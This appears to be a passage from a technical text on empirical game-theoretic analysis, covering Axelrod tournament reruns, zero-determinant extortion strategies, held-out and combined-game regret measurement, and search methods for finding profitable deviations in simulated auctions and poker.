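Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code for the strategies and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so chance had some influence on the original result. The choice of opponents also influenced it. Entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many of them designed programs to resemble it or to cooperate with programs like it. On average, players cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds.

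Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a modern library of 209. When they added one at a time, tit-for-tat won about 85 per cent of the tournaments. When they added four at a time, which allows 77 million combinations, it won 75 per cent. But when they added all 209 at once, the highest-placed original entry, Borufsen's program, came 16th. Automated training had produced eleven of the fifteen strategies above it.

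Adding a few strategies has little effect on a tournament of this kind because each contributes only a small part of every entrant's average score. If the winner stays the same after one or two are added, that is weak evidence that the list is complete. An equilibrium is easier to overturn, since one added strategy is enough if a player can profit by deviating to it.

Tit-for-tat's success with only the opponent's last move also led much of the later research to concentrate on *memory-one strategies*, which choose a move using only the outcome of the previous round, as *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. An analyst who takes candidates from this literature will find many such strategies but may overlook ones that use a longer record. Borufsen's program, for example, checks the opponent's cooperation rate every 25 rounds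 and starts defecting if the opponent seems random or hostile.

### Zero-determinant strategies

Even among memory-one strategies, researchers had missed an important possibility. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described *zero-determinant strategies*, which let one player enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the opponent does:

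$$\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma = 0$$

Here $s_X$ is the average payoff of the player using the strategy, $s_Y$ is the opponent's, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants that the first player chooses within certain limits. One choice fixes the opponent's payoff at a set number. Another is extortionate, for example

$$s_X - 1 = 3(s_Y - 1)$$

Both players earn 1 from mutual defection, and with this relation the extortioner's gain above 1 is three times the opponent's. The following strategy enforces the relation.

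| Previous round | Payoffs (extortioner, opponent) | $(s_X-1)-3(s_Y-1)$ for that round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each chance is 1/26 of the number in the third column, plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. The third column is therefore 26 times the difference between the chance of cooperating next and that 1 or 0. Over a long game this difference averages zero, because the chances and the 1s and 0s cover the same rounds, apart from one at each end. So the third column also averages zero however the opponent plays, and this is the extortionate relation.

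If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in 4/11. The extortioner averages $(7 \times 3 + 4 \times 5)/11 = 41/11$, or about 3.73, while the opponent averages $(7 \times 3)/11 = 21/11$, or about 1.91. Their gains above 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. If the opponent always defects to punish the extortioner, both payoffs fall to 1. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating if the extortioner never changes strategy.

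Several familiar strategies already had the linear property. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, list always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which enforces equal payoffs. Researchers had therefore worked with examples of this family for decades, mostly without noticing what its other members could do.

Extortion works less well in a population where successful strategies spread. When an extortioner meets tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat enforces $s_X = s_Y$ and the extortioner enforces $s_X - 1 = 3(s_Y - 1)$, so both must average 1, whereas two tit-for-tat players average 3. Extortioners also average only 1 against each other, which prevents them from taking over a population of cooperators. Once extortioners are common, a cooperator does better against them than they do against each other, averaging 1.91.

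Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, make this objection to Press and Dyson and extend it to strategies that fix the opponent's payoff. Their example is a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to an average of 2. It earns about 2.45 against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. Pavlov earns only 2 in that match, but 3 against another Pavlov player. Both strategies therefore earn 2 against the zero-determinant strategy, but Pavlov earns more against Pavlov. In Adami and Hintze's calculations, Pavlov drives out the zero-determinant strategy from any starting mixture.

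The objection also depends on which strategies are listed. Adami and Hintze also consider zero-determinant players who can recognise one another and cooperate when they meet. Against players who always defect, such a group takes over once it makes up more than 20 per cent of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be temporary, because opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition.

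Not all zero-determinant strategies exploit their opponents. Knight and colleagues combined the entries from Axelrod's second tournament with those from a later one that included several zero-determinant strategies. A generous zero-determinant strategy, which scores lower than its opponent when cooperation breaks down, came first, and tit-for-tat came fourth.

### Trained policies and recorded behaviour

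Trained strategies did well in the larger tournament, but using training to generate the candidates can still leave strategies out. A trained *policy* is a strategy, often a neural network, whose numerical settings a learning algorithm has adjusted to raise its payoff. Wellman and colleagues point out that the form of the policy restricts the strategy set, because some strategies in the base game may not correspond to any setting of those numbers. For example, a network that receives only today's prices cannot learn to react to yesterday's. What a policy learns also depends on its training opponents, so a policy that has never played against an extortioner has had no reason to learn how to deal with one.

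The choice of permitted actions can exclude whole kinds of behaviour. A trading policy that can place orders but not cancel them cannot learn *spoofing*, placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they execute. A bidder with only one account cannot submit bids under extra identities. If the simulator itself rules out these actions, strategies that use them are missing from the base game as well as from the list of candidate strategies, so even full-game regret does not measure what a player could gain from them.

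Records of human behaviour have the advantage of showing what people actually did. But they rarely give a full strategy, which specifies an action for every situation that could arise. A log may record that a bidder offered 12 for a good, but not what the same bidder would have offered after losing the previous round. The analyst has to fill in the missing actions with assumptions.

People also behave differently as conditions change. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, subjects played against computer programs that used extortionate or generous zero-determinant strategies. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. Once the subjects had learned, they cooperated at similar rates with both. A model of human players based on short games,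 or on games against other people, could therefore rank the two strategies wrongly.

### Using one list for two mechanisms

Using the same list to compare two mechanisms can mislead an analyst, even if it seems fair, because the list may suit one set of rules and not the other. In the earlier two-bidder auction, the fractions 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 include the true equilibrium strategy for the first-price format, so the analyst correctly predicts revenue of 0.333. In the second-price format, where the best bid is one's full value, both bidders choose 0.7, the closest fraction available, and the predicted revenue is $0.7 \times 1/3 = 0.233$. The first-price auction therefore appears to raise 43 per cent more, although the two formats actually raise the same amount.

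A list suited to the second-price auction also distorts the comparison. If bidders can bid 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 times their values, those in the second-price auction can bid their full values, and its predicted revenue is correct at 0.333. In the first-price auction both bidders choose 0.8, so predicted revenue is 0.533 and the format appears to raise 60 per cent more. Using one list for both formats does not make the errors cancel, because the strategies each list omits matter in only one format. The comparison would be fairer if the analyst made a similar effort to find good strategies for each format.

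The same problem affects tournaments when the rules change. Jordan and colleagues note that the 2005 supply-chain programs may have been at a disadvantage under the 2006 rules, which revealed opponents' identities at the start. This may partly explain why PhantAgent's gain was larger under those rules, though the gain from switching to TacTex was smaller.

Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player's intended move would be reversed. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program finished ahead of tit-for-tat. They caution that this test is not entirely fair to the entrants, many of whom would probably have added ways to recover from mistakes if the rules had included errors. Cooperation might have fallen less with programs written for the new rules.

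### The case for short lists

Despite these gaps, a short list of strategies can answer some questions well. Wellman and colleagues argue that a restricted game is directly relevant when its strategies represent what real participants do. If every bidder in a market used the same commercial software with three settings, a list of those settings would cover the bidders' choices. Better strategies might exist, but they would not affect the market until somebody used them.

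Kiekintveld adds two arguments that do not require the list to be representative. First, a short list can show that a profile is not an equilibrium, because the profile's regret against the listed strategies is a lower bound on its regret in the full game. Second, if no listed strategy is a profitable deviation from a profile, that is some evidence in the profile's favour, particularly if the listed strategies are better than average. Kiekintveld remarks that it would be very surprising if a randomly generated supply-chain strategy were a profitable deviation from a profile of tournament programs.

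That is probably true, but people rarely choose new strategies at random. The 2006 entrants had a year to improve their programs and could study the ones that rivals had released. The three that Jordan and colleagues tested against the 2005 equilibrium were among the best of 2006, so their success does not show that a typical new program would have gained. Still, a list of strategies drawn from real participants can go out of date within a year when those participants are trying to win.

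## Measuring regret against strategies outside the list

In the two-bidder auction, a short calculation gave the full-game regret of a restricted equilibrium exactly. Few simulated games allow that. Analysts instead try some strategies from outside the list and record the largest gain. If $T_i$ is the set of strategies they test for player $i$, the measured regret is

$$\epsilon_i^{T}(\sigma) = \max\left(0,\ \max_{t \in T_i} \left[ u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \right]\right) \le \epsilon_i^{\Gamma}(\sigma)$$

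Like regret within the list, this is only a lower bound on full-game regret, unless the tested strategies happen to include a best response.

When both bidders in that auction use the fraction 0.7, each earns 0.100 and the full-game regret is 0.019. An analyst who tests 0.6 finds a gain of 0.014. One who tests 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 finds no gain, because the best of these, 0.3, also earns 0.100. Testing a hundred fractions between 0.7 and 1 would find no gain either. A positive gain is enough to reject the profile, but finding no gain supports the profile only to the extent that the test was likely to find a profitable deviation if one existed.

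### Exact and trained best responses

Computing an exact best response gives the true regret rather than a lower bound. With the other players' strategies fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary decision problem, which a computer can solve in a small game by working backwards from the final moves. Researchers often use Leduc poker because it is small enough for this. Its deck has six cards, in two suits and three ranks. Two players each put 1 into the pot, receive one private card and bet. They then see a shared card and bet again, with raises fixed at 2 or 4.

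In larger games, a learning algorithm has to search for the best response and may not find it. *Policy Space Response Oracles* notes that regret estimates become more accurate as this search improves. A weak search makes a profile look more stable than it is, so an analyst who uses less training will tend to report lower regret.

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fairly demanding version of this test on strategies learned without access to the true game. In most of its experiments, the researchers take the profiles from the last 20 of 40 rounds of learning and train a new response to each in the true game. They add these responses to the strategies already learned, re-estimate every payoff from 1,000 simulations, and measure each profile against the whole pool. Pooling helps because a response trained against one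 profile may also exploit another profile whose own response was trained badly.

### Held-out strategies

Training a response to every profile takes a lot of computation. Analysts can use less by testing their result against a fixed set of *held-out strategies*, which they use only for that test.

Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, used such a set to compare versions of policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO repeatedly trains a new strategy against some mixture of the existing ones and adds it to the list. Each run produces its own list, so regret measured only within a run is not comparable with regret measured within another. Smith and colleagues therefore added the same held-out strategies to every run's test. If $X_i$ is the run's own list for player $i$ and $H_i$ is the held-out set, their *proxy regret* is

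$$\hat{\epsilon}_i(\sigma) = \max\left(0,\ \max_{t \in X_i \cup H_i} u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\right)$$

They add the proxy regrets of all players to get one number for the profile.

The outer maximum replaces negative values with zero. Smith and colleagues include it because every held-out strategy may do worse than the profile. This can happen when the test uses $H_i$ alone, but not when the test set also includes the strategies that the profile mixes, because the best of those earns at least the mixture's average. Clipping discards the size of any loss. In the supply-chain tournament, the best 2005 program would have lost $0.57 million by replacing a strategy in the 2006 equilibrium. The clipped figure would be zero, the same as for a program that broke even.

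The held-out strategies came from the solutions of separate PSRO runs, with six in most games and nine in one. To check that they differed from one another, Smith and colleagues played them against each other and collected the situations that arose, which numbered 4,483 in Leduc poker. They removed duplicates, since the opening of the game would otherwise count too heavily, and compared the strategies' preferred actions in the remaining 282.

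All the held-out strategies in this test came from the same general training procedure, so they may miss the same deviations as the strategies under test, even when the two groups choose different actions. The measure also differs between runs because $X_i$ does. In Gathering, a game where players compete for apples that regrow faster when more are left nearby, one new method used a quarter as many simulations as standard PSRO and reached about 30 per cent less measured regret. Both regret measurements are lower bounds, so the true regrets could differ by more or less.

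### Keeping the test separate

A held-out set stops being a fair test once it influences the analysis. For example, an analyst might find that a held-out strategy gains 5, add it to the list, and solve the game again. The new restricted equilibrium has zero regret against that strategy by definition, so repeating the test provides no evidence about other omitted strategies.

Less direct uses of the held-out strategies have a similar effect. If an analyst runs a training procedure twenty times and publishes the profile with the lowest held-out regret, some of that profile's apparent stability will come from a lucky match with the held-out strategies. Adjusting the learning rate or the length of training until the held-out result improves creates the same problem.

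Smith and colleagues also needed opponents to choose such settings. They first found settings that worked against a random opponent and used them in a preliminary PSRO run. They then used five opponents from that run's solution to choose the final settings from 300 candidates. They built the evaluation strategies from independent runs whose results they did not otherwise report.

In a fair procedure, analysts fix the list, the training settings and the rule for choosing a profile before anyone looks at the held-out results. If the results lead them to change the analysis, they need a new held-out set. Strategies written by other people are especially useful, such as the 43 programs researchers have used to test AI players at repeated rock-paper-scissors. The 2006 supply-chain programs were a natural test of this kind because nobody could have used them to compute the 2005 equilibrium.

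Even a well-maintained set of good strategies may miss the particular weaknesses that a best response to a profile would exploit, because the analyst chooses the set without knowing which profile it will be used to test.

### The combined game

Researchers who have trained strategies in several separate runs can pool them and simulate the missing combinations. In this *combined game*, they can test a profile from one run against strategies from every other. In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman checked this test in Leduc poker, where they could also compute exact best responses.

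They compared three ways of choosing the opponents against which each new strategy trains:

- *Double oracle* uses the current restricted equilibrium.
- *Fictitious play* uses an equal mixture of all the opponent's strategies so far.
- *Projected replicator dynamics* uses an approximate equilibrium that gives every listed strategy at least a small probability.

Each method had three runs of 150 strategies, so the combined game had 1,350 strategies per player and about 1.8 million profiles. Wang, Ma and Wellman took the restricted equilibria from successive stages of each run and measured their regret in both the full game and the combined game.

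Profiles with high regret in the full game often had low regret in the combined game, despite the large number of test strategies. The ranking of the methods also changed. Fictitious play produced the profiles with the highest regret in the full game, but those profiles appeared more stable than the others in the combined game.

Lower bounds on regret can rank profiles in the wrong order when some are closer to the true regret than others. Suppose one profile has a true regret of 10 and another has a true regret of 6. If the best strategy in the pool gains 1 against the first profile and 5 against the second, both gains are correct lower bounds, but the first profile looks more stable even though it is less stable.

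Wang, Ma and Wellman suggest that fictitious play's strategies were harder for the other methods' strategies to exploit because they had been trained against a broad mixture of opponents. Another possible reason is that the combined game is a harder test for double oracle. At each round, double oracle trains a strategy to beat the current restricted equilibrium, so the pool contains a strategy trained to beat almost every equilibrium on which double oracle is judged. Fictitious play trains against the equal mixture instead, so the pool need not contain any strategy trained to beat its equilibria. The experiment did not separate this effect from others.

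The problem should be smaller in a transitive game, where strategies have a single order of strength. As Wang, Ma and Wellman point out, performance against part of such a game indicates performance against the whole. In an intransitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, strategies beat one another in a cycle, so performance against rock and paper doesn't indicate performance against scissors. A combined game can still show that a profile is unstable, but the experiment is a good reason not to rank methods by it alone.

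### Choosing which profile to measure

A list's regret also depends on which of its possible profiles the analyst measures. Wang, Ma and Wellman show this with a zero-sum game of three strategies. Double oracle and fictitious play both start from strategy 1 and add strategy 3, so their lists are identical. In the restricted equilibrium, both players use strategy 3, and the regret summed over the players is 4. An equal mixture of strategies 1 and 3 has a summed regret of 3.

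If the analyst judges double oracle by its equilibrium and fictitious play by its equal mixture, fictitious play appears to have found a better list. In the next round, fictitious play generates strategy 3 again. Its mixture now puts two-thirds of the probability on that strategy, and the regret falls to 2.73 even though no new strategy has been added to the list. Wang, Ma and Wellman found such comparisons in earlier research and recommended using the same rule to choose a profile from every method's list.

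They argue that the ideal choice is the *minimum-regret constrained profile*, a term that Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman introduced in 2010. It is the profile of listed strategies, pure or mixed, with the lowest full-game regret:

$$\bar{\sigma} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\sigma \in \Delta(X)} \sum_{i} \epsilon_i^{\Gamma}(\sigma)$$

Here $\Delta(X)$ is the set of all profiles that use only listed strategies. The minimum is zero exactly when the list contains all the strategies used in some equilibrium of the base game. Otherwise, it measures how close a profile in $\Delta(X)$ can come to being an equilibrium of that game.

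Finding this profile takes far more work than finding a restricted equilibrium. Every candidate requires a separate best-response calculation in the full game, and a search that improves the profile in small steps may stop at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wang, Ma and Wellman therefore tried the search in Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards and one round of betting. They drew random lists of strategies, solved each restricted game, and searched for the profile with the lowest regret. For five lists of five strategies per player, the regrets summed over both players were as follows.

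| List | Restricted equilibrium | Best profile found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

On every list, some other profile was more stable in the full game than the restricted equilibrium. Regret averaged 0.58 for the equilibria and 0.32 for the best profiles found. The stability of a list's equilibrium was also a poor guide to the stability of its best profile. Of the five lists, the third had the least stable equilibrium and the second had the most stable, but their best profiles were equally stable.

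The true minimum could be lower, because the search may have missed a better profile. An older version of the search did miss better profiles in some cases. On one list of seven strategies, it stopped at a regret of 0.44, although the restricted equilibrium had a regret of 0.33 and the newer search found a profile with a regret of 0.32.

### When the restricted equilibrium is the worst choice

A restricted equilibrium can even have the highest regret of any pure profile on its list. Wang, Ma and Wellman constructed a symmetric zero-sum game with these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

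| Own strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the list contains only strategies 1 and 2. Strategy 2 earns one more than strategy 1 against either of them, so both players use strategy 2 in equilibrium. But each player could gain 5 by switching to strategy 3, so the summed regret is 10. If both players use strategy 1, each could gain only 2 by switching to strategy 3, for a sum of 4. If one uses strategy 1 and the other uses strategy 2, the first could gain 6 by switching and the second could gain 1, for a sum of 7.

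The restricted equilibrium is therefore the least stable of the four pure profiles by this measure. If regret means the largest individual gain, the two profiles with different strategies are slightly less stable than the restricted equilibrium, with regret of 6 rather than 5. The profile in which both players use strategy 1 is the most stable by either measure, even though strategy 2 dominates strategy 1 on the list. Strategy 2 has a small advantage over strategy 1 but a much larger weakness against the omitted strategy.

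### Regularised solutions

An analyst who cannot calculate full-game regret cannot minimise it directly, but may get closer to the minimum by stopping short of an exact restricted equilibrium. Wang and Wellman (2023) tested this with regularised replicator dynamics in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. *Regularisation* here means preventing a solution from fitting the listed strategies too closely.

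The method starts by giving every listed strategy the same probability. It then repeatedly adjusts the probability of each strategy $s$ according to

$$\frac{d\sigma_i(s)}{dt} = \sigma_i(s)\left[u_i(s, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\right]$$

The process shifts probability from strategies that earn less than the player's current average to those that earn more. It stops once regret within the list falls to a chosen threshold. By design, the result is not a restricted equilibrium, because players could still gain by switching to another listed strategy.

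In two-player Leduc poker, Wang and Wellman found that this profile had much lower full-game regret than the exact restricted equilibrium throughout the run. The same was true when they generated the lists with double oracle, so the result did not depend on building the list with the new method.

This can happen in the three-strategy game above. If both players use strategy 2 with probability $p$ and strategy 1 otherwise, each could gain $1-p$ by switching to strategy 2 and $2+3p$ by switching to the omitted strategy 3. Moving towards the restricted equilibrium raises $p$, which lowers regret on the list and raises it in the full game. With a threshold of 0.35 for the summed regret on the list, the process stops at $p = 0.825$, where the summed regret in the full game is 8.95, compared with 10 at the restricted equilibrium.

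Stopping early can also increase regret in the base game. If the auction list is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the restricted equilibrium has no regret, but leaving any probability on 0.7 or 0.9 creates some. Wang and Wellman, who developed the method mainly to choose opponents for training new strategies, found that the amount of regularisation also matters. In Leduc poker, raising the threshold from zero first improved the final result of training and then made it worse. A threshold of 0.35 worked best with two players, and they used 0.6 with three.

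A regularised profile with low full-game regret is not necessarily a better forecast of behaviour. By construction, some player can profit by switching to a strategy already on the analyst's list, and real participants may know about that strategy too. The finding still shows that zero regret on the list is a poor reason to prefer the restricted equilibrium when important strategies may be missing.

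### What to report with a regret figure

A study should say where its test strategies came from, how many there were, and whether they influenced the list or the choice of profile, so that readers know which deviations its regret figure covers. It should also state whether that figure is the largest gain for any player or the sum of all players' gains. Even "full game" can mean a chosen set of strategies. For a network-defence game with $2^{100}$ possible combinations of actions, Wang and Wellman analysed 125 trained strategies in place of the whole game, so regret within that set leaves out any gains from deviating to other strategies.

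If the analyst searched for new deviations, the study should report the learning algorithm, the actions it could take, the amount of training and the number of attempts, including those that found nothing. It helps to test the same search on a smaller version of the game where the best response is known. If the search recovers only half of the possible gain there, its failure to find a gain in the larger game is weak evidence that none exists.

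Regret should also be compared with the scale of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies regret by 1,000 without changing anyone's incentives. In a random game with payoffs from −1,000 to 1,000, Wang, Ma and Wellman report a summed regret of 615 for one restricted equilibrium, or about 15 per cent of the payoff range per player. The first Kuhn poker equilibrium has a summed regret of 0.50 with payoffs from −2 to 2, or about 6 per cent of the range per player. In an auction, regret as a share of the player's payoff is often easier to interpret, but this share is undefined in a zero-sum game where the average payoff is zero.

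The lower-bound argument assumes exact payoffs, so sampling error can push measured regret above the true full-game regret. Suppose 50 test strategies all have a true gain of zero, and their estimated gains have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate will average about 2.2. Even with only one such strategy, clipping negative estimates to zero raises the average to about 0.4. The analyst can avoid this bias by using one set of simulations to choose the best deviation and a new set to estimate its gain without clipping.

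A confidence interval for that gain accounts for simulation noise but not for the chance that another training run would have found a better deviation, so a study should also show how much the result varies between runs. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) proves a full-game version of the earlier bound on sampling error. If every estimated payoff is within $e$ of the truth and a profile's estimated regret is $g$, its full-game regret is at most $2e + g$, but only if the list contains the best response to that profile.

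## Searching a strategy family for a profitable deviation

A fixed set of test strategies may contain none that exploits the profile an analyst has found. The analyst can instead search for one by trying many versions of a single rule against that profile and keeping the version that earns the most. Researchers call this *black-box* search because it uses only the versions tried and what each one earned, and needs no equations for the payoffs.

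### The procedure

1. Fix the profile $\sigma$ and choose the player $i$ who may deviate. All the others keep their strategies. If those are mixed, the simulator draws a pure strategy for each of them in every run.
2. Choose a *strategy family*, a set of strategies $s_\theta$ generated by varying the parameters $\theta$ of one rule or program. The parameters might be two numbers in a bidding rule or thousands of weights in a neural network.
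3. Simulate a candidate many times, average its payoff, and subtract the payoff from staying with $\sigma$. This estimates the gain

$$g(\theta) = u_i(s_\theta, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)$$

4. Let an *optimiser*, a program that looks for high values of a function, propose the next candidate from the results so far. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.
5. Re-test the candidate with the highest estimate on fresh runs, with new random draws.

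If the players are not interchangeable, the analyst repeats the search for each of them. If the re-test confirms a positive gain, the profile is not an equilibrium of the base game.

Step 3 uses most of the computing time, and analysts can often reduce it by reusing random draws. In the two-bidder first-price auction, suppose both bidders use the fraction 0.7 and the analyst wants to estimate one bidder's gain from switching to 0.5. With separate draws, a standard error of 0.01 for the gain requires about 430 runs of each fraction. If both fractions are tested on the same private values, about 130 runs of each are enough, because a lucky draw raises both payoffs and partly cancels out of the difference.

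However long a search runs, it cannot find a deviation more profitable than the best one in its family. When both bidders use the fraction 0.2, the full-game regret is 0.060, but a search over constant fractions will settle near 0.28, which gains only 0.032. A family that also varies a cap on the bid contains the best response. Larger families take more computation to search, though. With ten values per parameter, a family with one parameter has ten candidates and a family with five has 100,000.

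### Optimisers and local peaks

Optimisers differ in how they use earlier results to choose the next candidate.

| Method | Next candidate | What it needs | Where it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | The next combination of preset values | Few parameters | The best value lies between or beyond the grid points |
| Genetic search | A recombination of high-earning candidates, with random changes | Many simulations, and a coding of strategies whose parts combine well | The candidates become too alike, or lucky ones survive |
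| Simulated annealing | A random change to the current candidate | A schedule for accepting fewer losses over time | The schedule tightens while the search is near a minor peak |
| Bayesian optimisation | The point that looks most promising in a statistical model of the results | Few parameters and fairly smooth payoffs | The model smooths over a jump or a narrow peak |
| Evolution strategies | A step towards the random changes that earned more | Many simulations, which can run in parallel | Small changes miss distant peaks, and large ones blur narrow peaks |
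| Reinforcement learning | A policy adjusted by the rewards from its own actions | Observations and rewards during play | The policy rarely tries the sequence of actions that pays |

Some of these problems arise even when the search is over a single bid. Suppose a bidder with a value of 0.6 faces an opponent who bids 0.7 of their value, up to a maximum of 0.4. A bid $x$ below 0.4 earns $(0.6-x)x/0.7$ on average, which peaks at 0.129 when $x = 0.3$ and falls to 0.114 as $x$ approaches 0.4. But any bid above 0.4 always wins, so a bid of 0.41 earns 0.19.

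A grid search over 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 returns 0.3, as does a search that starts at 0.2 and moves uphill in small steps. Bayesian optimisation may also miss the jump if its early trials all fall below 0.4, because the payoffs there look like a smooth hill that peaks at 0.3.

Simulated annealing can escape the lower peak because it sometimes accepts a worse candidate. It accepts a loss of $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the *temperature* $T$ falls during the search. To get from 0.3 to 0.4 in small steps, the search has to accept losses that add up to 0.014. The chance of accepting them all in a row is about 24 per cent at a temperature of 0.01 but less than one in a million at 0.001. A search that cools too quickly will probably stay at 0.3, although one that also makes large random changes may jump past the dip.

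Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, compared simulated annealing with stochastic approximation, which estimates the slope of the payoff and moves uphill. Both methods searched for a best response among bidding rules of the form $\alpha v + \beta$, where $v$ is the bidder's value, against opponents who bid a random fraction of their values. The games were first-price, second-price and shared-good auctions, and each search ran for 150 iterations with 5,000 payoff samples per iteration.

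With two bidders and no minimum price, an existing program could calculate the exact best response, so Vorobeychik and Wellman could measure how far each search fell short of it. When the best response was a straight line, the searches came orders of magnitude closer to it than a randomly chosen slope did. In the first-price auction, the best response is a straight line if the opponent bids at least half of their value. If the opponent bids a smaller fraction, such as 0.2, the best response levels off at a cap. The searches then did somewhat worse, though still much better than the random slope.

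Simulated annealing beat stochastic approximation in nearly all the two-bidder tests, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Vorobeychik and Wellman suggest that stochastic approximation used too much of its budget estimating slopes and that the problems suited a search not confined to nearby candidates.

Simulated annealing is also guaranteed to converge to the best strategy in the family if payoffs vary continuously with the parameters, the temperature falls to zero, sampling error shrinks faster than the temperature, and a few other conditions hold. The jump at 0.4 breaks the continuity condition. Even when the conditions hold, convergence can be slow. Vorobeychik and Wellman built an equilibrium-finding method with a similar guarantee and tested it on a five-bidder first-price auction. In that test, switching every player to the latest approximate best response gave profiles with lower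 regret, although that procedure has no such guarantee in general.

A neural network has far more parameters than a straight line, which has two. Li and Wellman (2021), in *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games*, trained networks that take a bidder's private values and return bids. Each training step adds random noise to all the weights, tries the same noise with its sign reversed, and moves the weights towards whichever version earned more. The move is averaged over several draws of noise. For a network with 1,400 weights, their rule gives 25 draws, which makes 50 versions because each draw is tried with both signs. Each version plays 5,000 simulated auctions, so a single step takes 250,000 auctions.

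Li and Wellman used one such search to find best responses and another to find a strategy with low regret against them. Together the two searches recovered the known equilibria of first-, second- and third-price auctions, but not the known equilibrium of an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid whether or not they win.

### Genetic search in a double auction

Phelps, Marcinkiewicz and Parsons (2006), in *A Novel Method for Automatic Strategy Acquisition in N-player Non-zero-sum Games*, used genetic search in a double auction, a market where buyers and sellers both make offers. In their version, twelve traders submit offers, and all trades then take place at a single price. They began with three strategies:

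- *Truth-telling* offers exactly what the good is worth to the trader.
- *Roth-Erev* learns from past profits how far to move its offer away from that value.
- *Gjerstad-Dickhaut* uses past offers to estimate how likely the market is to accept each price, then makes the offer with the highest expected profit.

To predict which strategies traders would adopt, Phelps and colleagues used replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. Of the random starting mixtures, 94 per cent led to the whole population using Gjerstad-Dickhaut, and the rest led to a mixture of 88 per cent truth-telling and 12 per cent Roth-Erev. But when they raised Roth-Erev's payoffs by 5 per cent and lowered the other strategies' payoffs by 2.5 per cent, 61 per cent of starting mixtures led to Roth-Erev. This suggested that a slightly better version of Roth-Erev might spread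 widely, so they searched for one.

Each strategy in the family was coded as a string of 50 ones and zeros, which makes about $10^{15}$ possible strings. The string specified the learning algorithm (one of four), its parameters, and the number and size of the markups it could choose from. The genetic search kept 100 strings at a time. In each generation it favoured the fitter strings, combined parts of them in pairs, and occasionally flipped a digit. The search ran for 32 generations and took about 1,800 hours of processor time.

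Phelps and colleagues scored a candidate by its *basin of attraction*, the share of starting mixtures from which the population comes to adopt it, rather than by its gain from deviating. This requires many more simulations. With twelve traders and four strategies, 364 of the 455 profiles include the candidate, so all 364 must be simulated for each new candidate. Finding the gain from deviating when everyone else uses Gjerstad-Dickhaut requires only one new profile per candidate.

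Phelps, McBurney and Parsons argue in *A Novel Method for Strategy Acquisition* that in many economic settings it is more useful to find strategies that participants are likely to adopt than strategies that perform well against all opponents.

The search had to simulate so many profiles that it could run only a few hundred games of each, even in the last generation, so the scores were noisy. Phelps and colleagues chose the fittest string of the final generation, which had also ranked first in five of the previous ten generations. They then simulated all 455 profiles again with 10,000 games each. The population now moved from 97 per cent of starting mixtures to about two-thirds of the new strategy and one-third truth-telling. The new strategy also dominated the original Roth-Erev, so it was a profitable deviation from the old mixture of truth-telling and Roth-Erev.

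The other 3 per cent of starting mixtures still ended with everyone using Gjerstad-Dickhaut. If a lone trader gained by switching to the new strategy, it would spread and this could not happen. So the search greatly changed the prediction of what traders would adopt, but it did not find a profitable deviation from the equilibrium that had attracted 94 per cent of starting mixtures.

The new strategy, which chooses among only six small markups, may also depend on how the simulator draws traders' private values. Phelps and colleagues suspect that their method left too little variation in the gaps between neighbouring traders' values. A trader whose value is close to the market price can then shift the price slightly with little risk of losing the trade. Early checks suggested that the strategy's success was very sensitive to how they drew the values. Fresh runs cannot reveal this problem because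 they draw values in the same way, so the analyst has to change the simulator's assumptions and test the strategy again.

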